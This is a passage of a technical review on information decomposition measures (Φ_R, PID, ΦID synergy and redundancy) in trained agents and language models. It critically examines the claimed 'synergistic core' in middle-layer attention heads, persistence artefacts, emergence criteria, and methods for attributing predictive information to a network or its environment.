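*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) gives reason for caution about the reported link between reward and Φ_R, the integration measure corrected for double-counted redundancy. It compares one recurrent internal variable in trained active inference agents with the same variable in untrained agents of the same design. Most of the Φ_R was present before training, because the recurrent connections supply it, and learning lowered the total.

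Learning did change the makeup of that total. The component for information that only the whole carries, both now and at the next step, went from negative to positive. It stayed about the same when the environment switched to a different regime, while the component for the whole's influence on its individual parts adapted to the switch. Φ_R alone would not have shown either change. But the individual components depend on disputed redundancy rules much more than Φ_R does, so this result, though more interesting, is less secure.

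The two findings concern different agents and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a rise in Φ_R during training is not a general sign of learning, and that experiments need an untrained network of the same design as a control.

Reward can be a poor guide to what an agent has learned. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on hidden automata, small machines that move between a fixed number of states in response to inputs. The agent controls the machine only partly and can't observe its state directly. Allchin knows the true state at every step, so he can test whether it can be recovered from the agent's network. He can also express the reward as a fraction of the best any agent could achieve.

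This distinguishes an agent that never learned the state from one that encodes it but still acts badly. Weak training methods produced agents that did no better than random play and encoded nothing detectable about the state. The hardest machines were permutation automata, in which no input takes two states to the same next state. An agent that loses track of the state can't reset such a machine to a known one. The agents failed to encode the state for 86 of 103 permutation automata that Allchin had set aside for testing.

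Most of those failures came with low reward, so high reward and encoding the state usually went together. In rare cases an agent earned high reward without encoding the state. Even a close correlation between reward and Φ or a related measure would therefore not show whether the measure tracked the agent's record of the hidden state or some other way of earning the same reward. The state can be tested for directly here because Allchin built the machines and knows their hidden states.

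## What the measures show in deep networks and language models

The maze controllers have twelve units and the block-catching controllers have eight, few enough to calculate Φ exactly. A language model can have more than a thousand attention heads, so researchers must use measures that take less computation, such as the information that one layer passes to the next or the average synergy over pairs of units. The boldest claim from this work is that language models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers as they learn, and that their performance depends on it.

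### Earlier studies of deep networks

In 2017 Tax, Mediano and Shanahan used PID to follow the training of generative networks, which learn to produce data resembling their training examples, and found that the training had two phases. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that learned representations move from redundancy to synergy.

Marrow and colleagues fed random values into each layer instead of real inputs, because a network that generalises has to handle new inputs and they wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular data set. They tracked small networks as they learned to classify flowers and handwritten digits. The information passing between layers changed most while the error was falling fastest, and it levelled off once the networks began to overfit, or learn the peculiarities of their training examples.

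They also measured joint effects by subtracting what passes between single pairs of units from the total:

φ_feedforward = I(L₁; L₂) − Σ I(i; j),

where L₁ and L₂ are neighbouring layers and the sum runs over every unit i in L₁ and every unit j in L₂. A unit that computes the XOR of two inputs gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Two units that copy the same input give 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The result is a net value, like whole-minus-sum information. It grew larger in the digit networks than in the flower networks, probably, Marrow and colleagues think, because digits require more joint effects. But the digit networks were also bigger, with 25 inputs instead of 4, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

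Two later studies used PID to measure changes in synergy. Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) found that representational complexity, which is roughly how many units an observer has to read together to get a piece of information, fell from layer to layer and over the course of training. Proca and colleagues (2024) found that synergy rose as networks learned more tasks. These findings are compatible unless synergy is a general sign of sophistication. A classifier benefits from making the label easy to read from its last layers, while a network with many tasks may have to combine the same inputs in different ways.

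### Finding the synergistic core

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Unlike the heads, the MLP processes each position in the text separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated each attention head as a unit, except in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they used the experts. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories, from grammar correction and simple arithmetic to imaginative writing and social situations. Each model answered each prompt with 100 tokens, and they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

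They then applied ΦID to every pair of series, using synergy-to-synergy to measure synergy and redundancy-to-redundancy to measure redundancy. They averaged both measures over prompts and over each head's partners, ranked the heads on each measure, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head with a synergy rank of 900 and a redundancy rank of 200 would score 700.

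The average score was highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and the output. This inverted U appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and among DeepSeek's experts.

The score is purely relative, so it doesn't show that any layer has more synergy than redundancy in bits. A head can also score high through low redundancy alone. With 1,000 heads, one that has middling synergy and the lowest redundancy scores about 500, while one that has the most of both scores 0. To compare models, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to span the same range, so every model has a peak somewhere, even if its layers hardly differ. But the procedure doesn't force that peak into the middle, and its appearance there in several model families is a real regularity.

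The researchers tested whether the inverted U comes from training by using Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The earliest copies had no inverted U, but it emerged gradually in later ones and then stabilised. This suggests that training produces the pattern, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

The method follows *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), in which Andrea Luppi and colleagues decomposed interactions between human brain regions. They associated redundancy mainly with sensorimotor processing and synergy with complex cognition. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found a second parallel when they treated the heads as a network, using the pairwise values as link strengths. As in the brain, the synergy network had short paths between heads, and the redundancy network formed clusters. Some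 clustering is expected in any redundancy network, because two nodes that each vary closely with a third tend to vary with each other.

### Removing and retraining heads

To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the damaged model's next-token probabilities with the intact model's. They gave both models text that the intact model had written, so an early error couldn't compound. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the damaged one gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

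In all four models, removing heads or experts in order of score changed the output more than removing them in random order. Divergence doesn't show whether the output got worse, since a model that reworded a correct answer would also diverge. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, after adding random noise to the connections of the top-scoring 25% of units. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random units, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant units.

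They also retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. Under reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy.

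They report this advantage as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. It was about 1.4 against the random half and about 5.0 against the redundant half. With five runs on each side, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 2.8 for the random half and 2.5 to 7.5 for the redundant half. The advantage over redundant heads is therefore clear, but the advantage over random heads could be anything from negligible to very large. A random half shares about half its heads with the synergistic half, which makes a difference between them harder to detect.

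A large g can also correspond to a small gain in accuracy if the runs are very consistent. The result does not show how much of the gap comes from synergistic heads being good to train and how much from redundant heads being bad to train.

For each run, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported the best accuracy from six evaluations made between steps 2,500 and 5,000. Because the evaluations are noisy, the best of six is usually higher than a typical one. They did this for all three conditions, so it shouldn't favour the synergistic heads unless accuracy fluctuated more in those runs. Reporting the average or final accuracy as well would show whether it affected the comparison.

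They suggest that the results differ between the two training methods because supervised fine-tuning mostly leads to memorisation, which can happen anywhere in a model, while reinforcement learning leads to generalisation, which depends on synergy. The experiment can't establish this because the two methods also used different training data. Five runs without a significant difference are also weak evidence that no difference exists. A direct test would measure whether the advantage of synergistic heads is significantly larger under reinforcement learning than under supervised training on the same problems.

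### A second group of researchers

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to mathematical reasoning. They also recorded the length of each head's output and computed ΦID for every pair of heads, but they used ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They subtracted the redundancy value from the synergy value instead of taking the difference in ranks, and they call synergy "composition" and redundancy "preservation".

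High-scoring heads were again concentrated away from the first and last layers in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their location varied more than "middle layers" suggests. They were in the early to middle layers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and covered a broader early-to-middle range in the 14-billion-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues count any concentration in the interior layers as support, which is a looser prediction than a peak at the centre.

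Their ablation test in a Gemma 3 model also agreed with the earlier result. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when high-scoring heads were removed first, moderately when heads were removed at random, and least when low-scoring heads were removed first. They left the first and last layers out of this test, so damage to those layers, which read in and write out text, can't explain the order.

In a separate experiment that did not use information decomposition, Zhang and colleagues wrote sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA in two vocabularies with no words in common, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern from what one layer contributes when the model reads the first vocabulary, then tested it on the second, and vice versa. Transfer worked best in the middle layers, where individual words were also harder to identify.

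This supports the view that middle layers represent abstract relations, and it doesn't depend on a disputed redundancy function. But it doesn't show that these layers hold the relations synergistically, because the classifier would do just as well if every head in a middle layer carried the whole pattern. In that case, the information would be entirely redundant.

The two groups agree on where high scores occur and what happens when the high-scoring heads are removed. But they converted heads into numbers in the same way and used the same decomposition, so any artefact of the method would appear in both studies.

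### Synergy or position in the network?

High-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, so removing them is largely the same as damaging the middle of the network. Random and low-scoring heads are mostly in other layers, so comparisons with them can't show whether the effect is specific to high-scoring heads or would follow from removing any heads in the middle layers. Neither group compared high-scoring heads with other heads at the same depth.

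The damage also differs in how concentrated it is. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, the top quarter of heads could all fall in eight middle layers, and removing them would leave those layers with no attention. Removing a random quarter would take about eight heads from each layer and leave about 24. Removing every head in any eight adjacent layers might do more harm than removing the same number spread evenly, regardless of their synergy.

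Concentration can't be the whole explanation, because the low-scoring heads are probably concentrated too, towards the two ends of the network, and damaging them did the least harm. Depth could explain this. When Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers one at a time, skipping middle layers tended to disturb later layers the most. They chose the layers by position, not by the scores of individual heads, so the middle of the network seems to matter regardless of those scores.

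Other work makes depth a less obvious explanation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues discuss several studies which found that removing or skipping middle layers caused little loss, the opposite of what we would expect if those layers were always the most important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests used tasks that needed little integration of information. Their own six categories range from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, so breaking down the ablation results by category could test this explanation.

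A fairly simple experiment would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. One run would remove the few heads with the highest synergy scores in each layer, and another would remove the same number with the lowest. If removing the high-scoring heads did more damage, the score would help predict a head's importance beyond what its layer already predicts. The same design would work for the fine-tuning experiment.

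### The redundancy rule and persistent activity

It is unclear which redundancy function produced the synergistic core. The methods section by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gives the formula for Williams and Beer's I_min, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule. Fernando Rosas is an author of both papers.

The minimum rule is more likely. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used a public implementation of ΦID by Pedro Mediano and others. Zhang and colleagues used the same implementation and state that they ran it with the minimum rule and a Gaussian estimator. They write the minimum rule as I_min, so confused notation could easily explain the mismatch. Only the settings of the original run could confirm that it used the minimum rule.

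The main objection, that the synergy between two heads could come from the persistence of each head's own activity, applies to both rules.

One can work out how large this effect is for heads. Suppose that two heads have nothing to do with each other, and that each one's activity at one token carries some information about its own activity at the next, a bits for the first head and b bits for the second. Under the minimum rule, solving the equations of ΦID gives

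synergy-to-synergy = 2 × min(a, b)

and no redundancy-to-redundancy. If activity follows a bell curve, a and b come straight from each head's correlation with its own next value.

| Two heads | Synergy-to-synergy (bits) | Redundancy-to-redundancy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated, both with a correlation of 0.9 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Unrelated, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Unrelated, no persistence | 0 | 0 |
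| Identical, with a correlation of 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 |

Two persistent heads that never interact therefore look highly synergistic. If most pairs of heads are only loosely related, ranking heads by average synergy would be close to ranking them by persistence. Subtracting the redundancy rank would then favour heads whose activity is persistent and differs from that of the others.

Training might well produce such heads in the middle layers. A head that tracks the topic of a paragraph could stay active for many tokens, while heads near the input might all react to each new token. If so, training would produce the pattern, which the untrained Pythia-1B lacked, without changing how much heads cooperate.

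The heads also all respond to the same text. If many of them produce longer vectors at every comma, their activity will be related even if none affects another. Surrogates that pair heads across different texts would show how much of the synergy comes from persistence, but not how much comes from shared input. Neither group describes such a control. Reporting each head's persistence next to its score would also help.

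This objection does not change the ablation results. Removing high-scoring heads does more damage than removing others, whatever the score measures. The score may therefore be useful for finding important heads, even if its name is misleading.

### MLPs, larger groups and other applications

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they left out MLPs, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge. Experts are usually MLPs, so the DeepSeek result partly fills this gap. Zhang and colleagues analysed MLPs, taking one number per layer, and found a gradual shift from preservation in earlier layers to composition in later intermediate ones. The distinct peak appeared only when they added attention. The shape of the core therefore depends on which parts of the model the analysis includes.

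Both groups also acknowledge that a single number per head is a simplification, or that pairs may miss interactions among larger groups. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines groups of three heads in the first layer of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Every triple had a negative value, meaning that the multi-information of the three heads was less than the sum of the mutual information of their pairs. For example, three copies of a fair bit have a multi-information of 2 bits, while their pairs add up to 3 bits. The result is consistent with a redundant outer region, but the analysis does not cover triples in the middle layers, where the synergistic core is supposed to be.

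Applications of PID to language models have multiplied in 2026, but they do not all define synergy the same way. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) both use the BROJA definition, which assigns no synergy to the two-bit copy. Their values are therefore not comparable with those used to identify the synergistic core.

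*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) uses PID terms more loosely. It studies models that take both images and text, and classifies their heads by masking one kind of input at a time and measuring the effect. It calls a head "redundant" if the head carries almost no information. A head that duplicates another's useful signal would be redundant in PID but not in this classification.

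Integrated information theory has also been applied to language models, though without a full calculation of Φ. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) dismisses that calculation as impractical and introduces "intrinsic information", a quantity that takes less compute. The paper computes it for each output token and uses it as a reward in training. Intrinsic information measures a system's power to make a difference to itself, which is only one of the two features that the theory requires of a conscious system. It omits the other, irreducibility to independent parts, which makes Φ a measure of integration. The paper explicitly does not claim that a model with these features is conscious.

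In IIT 3.0, a network whose signals run only forward has a Φ of zero, however complex its behaviour. This applies to a transformer while it computes a single token, because its signals run only forward through the layers. The generated text feeds back into the next computation, but to count that feedback an analyst would have to treat the text as part of the system.

### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

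Riedl and Rosas propose a formal criterion for emergence in AI, and the synergistic core is one of their main examples. AI researchers often call a capability "emergent" when they can't trace it to single components, or when a group of agents does better than any of its members. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims can't be compared or disputed without a formal criterion. Under their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task.

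Synergy-based emergence is different from the "emergent abilities" that researchers have reported when larger models suddenly succeed at tasks that smaller ones fail. Such jumps can be artefacts of how a benchmark awards points. The synergy criterion relates a system's parts to the whole, so it applies to a single model and does not depend on a scoring rule. For the same reason, it can't show whether an ability appears abruptly as models grow.

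They describe three tests. The simplest computes the synergy that pairs of parts carry about their own joint future. The strictest checks whether a chosen signal V of the whole system carries information about the system's future that its individual parts do not. This test requires the full statistics of the parts, which are rarely available for a large system. The third test, Ψ, is a less demanding screen.

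Riedl applied the first and third tests to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number without seeing the others' guesses, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Both tests gave positive results after corrections, including one for the persistence of each agent's own behaviour. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but their interaction did. To succeed, a group apparently needed agents that behaved differently from one another but kept to the same goal.

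The proposal also makes falsifiable predictions, which is one of its strengths. One concerns grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly begins to generalise. Riedl and Rosas predict that the O-information of the network's hidden units will switch from positive (mostly redundant) to negative (mostly synergistic) during the jump in test accuracy. They will count the prediction as false if O-information instead changes smoothly with training accuracy.

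Riedl and Rosas also predict that the more a task requires combining facts, the worse language models will do, even among tasks that people find equally hard. For example, some models gave the wrong answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance alone suggests walking, and only someone who combines it with the purpose of the trip sees that the car has to come along.

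They consider the objection that simpler measures would do the job. They answer that researchers should keep using simpler measures and treat PID as a framework for describing what those measures capture. This is sensible, but it weakens the demand for a precise criterion. The criterion is precise only when someone computes the synergy, which requires choosing between redundancy functions that give different results.

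The disagreement can change whether a system passes the pairwise test. Two units that each store their own bit and never interact would pass under the minimum rule but fail under BROJA. A null model that preserves each unit's persistence, like the one in the experiment with groups of agents, would catch this case. Riedl and Rosas ask for suitable null models, and for ablation before any causal claim. The evidence for the synergistic core includes ablation but not a suitable null model.

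Even a correct positive value is easy to obtain. Riedl and Rosas calculate 0.311 bits of synergy for a single AND gate, using another rule that Rosas helped to develop, and the minimum rule gives 0.5 bits. Few people would call the behaviour of an AND gate emergent. The words "only if" make synergy a necessary condition and allow for others, but the proposal includes none that would separate a logic gate from a language model.

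Some critics may also think that attention heads, groups of agents and people working with AI are too different to share one framework. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is an empirical question, which depends on whether predictions from one case hold in another. In their case of people working with AI, whether information counts as synergy depends on the choice of variables. In a study they discuss, people improved with an AI's help even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Perhaps the AI only prompted them to recall something they already knew. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy by definition, because the information appeared in neither the person's solo answers nor the AI's. If the analyst used the person's knowledge as the source instead of their solo answers, the same information would count as unique to the person.

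## Finding whether prediction comes from the network or its environment

A network's activity can carry information about its next input for two reasons. The network may generate the regularity itself, as a circuit in the spinal cord generates the rhythm of walking, or the regularity may already be in the input. In the second case, any network that registers the present input will seem to predict the next one. The hidden unit that copied the sticky coin is an example, because all of its 0.32 bits of information about the next reading came from the coin.

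In *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2020) proposed a way to tell whether prediction comes from the network or its environment. They first tested it on networks built so that the answer was known in advance.

### Splitting predictive information by source

The method uses four variables:

- M_now, the network's current activity
- S_next, the future stimulus
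- M_past, the network's activity one step ago
- S_past, the stimulus one step ago.

The predictive information is I(M_now; S_next), and it could have reached M_now from M_past, from S_past or from both. Candadai and Izquierdo apply PID, with S_next as the target and the other three variables as sources. Let Red(A; B) be the information about S_next that A and B each carry, and let [S_past, M_past] be the two past variables read together. The three terms are then

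from the stimulus = Red([S_past, M_past]; M_now) − Red(M_past; M_now)

from the network = Red([S_past, M_past]; M_now) − Red(S_past; M_now)

from either = Red(S_past; M_past; M_now).

The first line takes the information that current activity shares with past activity and the past stimulus together, then subtracts the information it shares with past activity alone. The remainder is available only when the past stimulus is included. The second line swaps the roles of activity and stimulus.

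Candadai and Izquierdo compute these terms separately at each moment, taking the probabilities across many trials instead of across time. The trials have to start differently, because a signal that is the same in every trial has no entropy at any moment.

Two small networks illustrate the method. In both, the stimulus alternates between 0 and 1. In the first, the follower, the stimulus alternates by itself and a hidden unit copies the stimulus's previous value. In the second, the driver, the hidden unit alternates by itself and the stimulus copies the unit's previous value. The stimulus and the unit each start at 0 or 1 at random.

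| Network and moment | Predictive information | From the stimulus | From the network | From either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follower, first step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower, later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driver, first step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driver, later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any redundancy rule with non-negative terms gives these values. The predictive information is 1 bit throughout, so it can't distinguish the two networks. The source terms can, but only at the first step. After that, the stimulus and the unit are synchronised, so the past of either is enough to predict what comes next. Averaged over a run of 500 steps, the term that identifies the source would be 0.002 bits. Discarding the first few steps as a warm-up period, a common precaution, would remove it entirely.

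The terms don't always add up to the predictive information. Candadai and Izquierdo count synergy between the two past variables as part of what each source transfers, so the first two terms both include it. Suppose M_now is on exactly when S_past and M_past differ, and the next stimulus copies M_now. If the past variables are independent fair bits, the predictive information is 1 bit, but the terms for the stimulus and the network are 1 bit each. Comparing each term between networks or moments is safer than reading the terms as shares of a total.

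### Oscillators and passive listeners

In their first experiment, Candadai and Izquierdo evolved 100 small recurrent networks to oscillate without any input. Each network's output drove a simple simulated environment, whose state followed the output with a lag. They also generated 100 random networks that had no effect on their environment, and fed them the signals recorded from the oscillators' environments, so both groups received the same stimuli. They recorded every network for 500 trials, each with a different starting condition.

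The oscillators and the passive networks carried similar amounts of information about the stimulus one time step ahead, even though the oscillators produced the signal and the passive networks only received it. The source terms distinguished the two groups in the same way as in the table. In the oscillators, the network was the only source of this information at first. The environment then synchronised with the network and the information became available from either, but the environment never supplied any that the network lacked. In the passive networks, the stimulus was the only source at first, and the network never supplied any information of its own.

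The method gives the correct answers in these cases, where the answers are already known. But these are the easiest cases, because information can flow in only one direction, while in most agents of interest it flows in both.

### Remembering a cue

The second experiment used a task that needs memory. A network receives a cue, a stimulus with a strength between 3 and 11, for 5 units of time. After a gap of 10 units, it receives a second stimulus, the probe, for 5 units. The network must output +1 if the probe is stronger than the cue and −1 if it is weaker. Candadai and Izquierdo evolved 100 networks of three neurons each to do this. The best scored 93.12%. It classified every probe correctly but lost points because its output was not exactly +1 or −1.

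In the first version of the task, the probe was always one unit above or below the cue. A network that encodes the cue therefore has information about the probe, whether or not it uses that information.

Candadai and Izquierdo tracked information about the cue through a trial of the best network. When the cue appeared, only the stimulus carried this information. As the neurons registered the cue, the information became available from both the stimulus and the network. After the cue disappeared, only the network held the information, until the probe arrived. The probe also carries information about the cue, so from then on the information was again available from either source.

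The comparison group was 100 random networks, made by shuffling the trained networks' parameters within each type, such as input weights or time constants. These networks couldn't do the task. Yet their total predictive information over the whole task was similar to that of the trained networks, as was their total predictive information about the probe during the cue stage. In both groups, the information during the cue stage came from the stimulus.

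The trained and random networks still carried similar amounts of information about the probe at the start of the delay. By the end, the trained networks had kept it but the random networks had lost much of it. This was the difference that mattered for the task, and averaging over time hid it.

This result comes mostly from the gap in the input, much as the maze result comes from the disappearance of the door signal, and hardly depends on the decomposition. During the delay the stimulus is absent in every trial, so it has no entropy and can't supply any information. The "from the network" term then reduces to the ordinary mutual information between current activity and the coming probe, as long as each state of the network follows from its previous state and input. An analyst could plot that mutual information over time and see the same difference without choosing a redundancy function.

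Candadai and Izquierdo then changed the environment without retraining the networks. Each cue could now be followed by any of nine probes instead of two. If all nine are equally likely, someone who knows the cue has log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, of uncertainty about the probe, compared with 1 bit before. The networks' information about the probe during the cue stage fell significantly, but they did the task just as well. They remembered the cue as before, and the drop occurred because the cue now gave less information about the probe.

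Predictive information can therefore fall without the network getting worse, or be high in a network that has learned nothing. Consistent with this, Lungarella and Sporns found that transfer entropy in a robot changed sixfold with the movement of a ball, even though the controller stayed the same.

### What to do with a new network

A researcher can test whether a trained network contributes to its own predictions by copying the design of the second experiment. The researcher disturbs the input at a known moment, by removing it or changing it suddenly, in many trials with different starting conditions, then computes the information about the later stimulus at each moment before and after the disturbance. Without a disturbance, the network and its input may stay synchronised, and measures of this kind will not show which one supplies the information.

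The same calculation on random networks shows how much of the prediction comes from the input and the architecture alone. Shuffling trained parameters, as Candadai and Izquierdo did, is a stricter control than drawing new ones, because it keeps the range of weights and time constants. The baseline can be well above zero, because a random network can have useful memory without training. *Dynamical complexity and computation in recurrent neural networks beyond their fixed point* describes a random recurrent network that predicts future steps of a chaotic signal well when only the readout is trained, using linear regression.

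The choice of target also matters. When the target is the next time step, a network can score well mostly by registering a slowly changing input. Memory helps more when the target is an event after a gap, so that target is more likely to separate trained networks from random ones.

### Transfer entropy and active information storage

Two older measures also track where information comes from. One is transfer entropy, which Lungarella and Sporns used on their robots. From the stimulus to the network, it is

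TE = I(M_now; S_past | M_past).

The other, active information storage, measures how much of a unit's past is used in its current state. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) uses measures of this family to test theories of predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its own input. These measures can be applied to recordings from experiments designed for other purposes, because the analyst doesn't have to specify what the neural activity represents.

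Candadai and Izquierdo point out that transfer entropy measures the information a source provides about the network, whereas the question here is what information the network then carries about the future stimulus. For example, if a hidden unit copies each toss of a fair coin, transfer entropy from the coin to the unit is 1 bit at every step, but the unit has no information about the next toss.

They also consider two ways to adapt conditional mutual information to the question. One is I(S_next; M_now | S_past), the information that current activity gives about the next stimulus beyond what the past stimulus provides. Attributing all of this information to past activity assumes that it has no other source. If the network also has a sensor that the analyst didn't record, information from that sensor would appear to come from the network.

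The other is I(S_past; S_next | M_past), the information the past stimulus gives about the next one beyond what past activity gives. This quantity leaves out current activity, M_now, so using it means assuming that everything useful in the past stimulus reached the network. With the sticky coin as the stimulus and a hidden unit that never changes, it is 0.32 bits, even though the unit carries no information.

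Conditioning on the network's past removes the information that this past and the input both provide about the network's next state, but it also adds their synergy. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) therefore uses PID to split transfer entropy into a state-independent part, unique to the input, and a state-dependent part, which also requires the network's previous state. If a unit copies its input, all of the transfer is state-independent. If the unit copies its input after being off and inverts it after being on, all of the transfer is state-dependent. With a fair random input, the total is 1 bit in both cases.

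### A disputed rule and a missing test

Computing the source terms requires a redundancy function, and Candadai and Izquierdo chose Williams and Beer's I_min because it keeps all the terms non-negative with four variables. But the weakness in I_min that the two-bit copy exposed can make the method miss a source completely. Suppose the next stimulus has a colour and a position, each a fair bit and independent of the other. The past stimulus reveals only the colour, past activity holds only the position, and M_now copies the colour from the stimulus. The correct result is 1 bit from the stimulus, but with I_min the method gives 0 bits from the stimulus, 0 from the network and 1 bit from either.

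Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, found a similar error in how I_min classifies transfer entropy. In their example, the target has two parts, one that keeps its own value and one that copies an outside source. The transfer doesn't depend on the target's previous state, but I_min classifies all of it as state-dependent. Their own measure correctly classifies all of it as state-independent. They also found that I_min tends to overstate redundancy more as the number of possible target values grows.

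The stimulus in both of Candadai and Izquierdo's experiments was a single number, so this error is less of a risk there than it would be with a camera image. I_min is also hard to replace, because Harder and colleagues define their measure for two sources and the method has three. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) suggests that PID itself may be incomplete with more than two inputs. If so, no replacement would fully fix the method.

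The information measures are also hard to estimate from limited data. Candadai and Izquierdo divided each dimension of the data into 100 bins and smoothed the result by averaging over shifted versions of the grid. If each of the three neurons counts as a dimension, the joint distribution of past activity, past stimulus and future stimulus has five dimensions and 10¹⁰ cells, but the first experiment had only 500 trials at each moment. Results were similar with 50 and 200 bins, though bias could still make trained and random networks look more alike than they are. Bias is less likely to explain why only the random networks lost the cue.

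*An information-theoretic quantification of the content of communication between brain regions* (Celotto, Bím and colleagues, 2023) raises a problem that would remain even with perfect estimates. The paper measures how much information one brain region sends to another about a chosen feature, such as the contrast of an image. An obvious candidate measure is the information about the feature that the sender's past shares with the receiver's present and that the receiver's past lacks. If the feature is the future stimulus, this equals the unique part of Candadai and Izquierdo's "from the stimulus" term.

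Celotto and colleagues point out that this quantity depends on how each region relates to the feature, but not on how the two regions relate to each other. It can therefore be positive when both regions encode the feature at different times and nothing passes between them. For example, suppose one clock controls both a lamp and a buzzer, and a network receives input only from the buzzer. An analyst who records the lamp but not the buzzer could conclude that the network's information came from the lamp.

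They solve this by computing a second quantity with the receiver's present activity as the target and taking the smaller of the two. They then pair the sender's activity in one trial with the receiver's in another trial that had the same feature value. This shuffling preserves what each region encodes but destroys any transmission within a trial, so a value no higher than in the shuffled data is not evidence of transmission. In simulations, the test correctly rejected cases where both regions encoded the feature independently.

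They also analysed brain recordings from people who judged the contrast of images. More information about contrast passed from lower to higher visual areas before correct choices than before errors (p = 0.001). Transfer entropy did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), which supports their view that what information is transferred can matter even when the total amount doesn't change. But their measure still uses I_min, and they tested it on simulated signals and brain data, not on trained networks.

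Candadai and Izquierdo argue that perturbing the stimulus and following the information over time recovers the true direction of influence in their models, but they don't expect this to hold in general. To establish a cause in the strict sense, an experimenter has to manipulate one variable at a time.

### Closed loops and larger networks

Both experiments are open-loop, meaning that either the network influences the environment or the environment influences the network. In natural behaviour both happen at once, so the past stimulus partly results from the agent's own earlier activity, and information attributed to the stimulus may have started in the network. Better estimation wouldn't solve this problem. Candadai and Izquierdo add that comparing moments fairly requires either the stimuli or the neural activity to have a fixed distribution, whereas in a closed loop each changes with the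 other. They leave the extension to freely moving animals to future work.

An agent can use its interaction with the environment as memory. The review *Information theoretic analysis of computational models as a tool* (2021) discusses an agent whose position encoded the size of an object it had perceived. An analysis of where the information comes from might attribute this memory to the environment, although the agent put the information there by moving.

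A closed-loop analysis therefore needs to include the agent's actions. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) defines an agent as maximally predictive if, given its memory, its past inputs and actions together add no information about the current input. This criterion shows whether the memory is complete, but not whether the regularity began in the agent or in its surroundings. To investigate where it began, one can replay an agent's recorded input, so that its actions no longer affect what it senses, and compare the result with the live loop.

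*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) studies larger agents in a closed loop, using trained classifiers instead of PID. The agents search a 7 × 7 grid for three resources while avoiding three threats and managing their energy, with noisy and incomplete observations. Hayes tested how well early activity predicts whether an agent will later complete the task safely and efficiently, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest score was 0.802, but several groups of variables predicted the outcome, including the observations.

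Some of the prediction could therefore come from the input rather than the network. But the observations also reflect the agent's skill, because a competent agent moves towards resources and then observes them nearby. Hayes also disturbed the agents' internal states, senses and energy regulation during test runs, and found changes in behaviour, in how well internal activity predicted success, or in both. Such interventions can show that an internal mechanism matters even when the observations also predict success.

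For larger networks, the main obstacle is the number of possible joint states. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural recordings, combines measures of the information each node encodes with measures of the information passed between nodes. The demonstration used a simulated network of four nodes with a known flow of information, where each node represented the combined activity of a brain area. Grouping units makes the calculation feasible, but it can hide exchanges between units in the same group.

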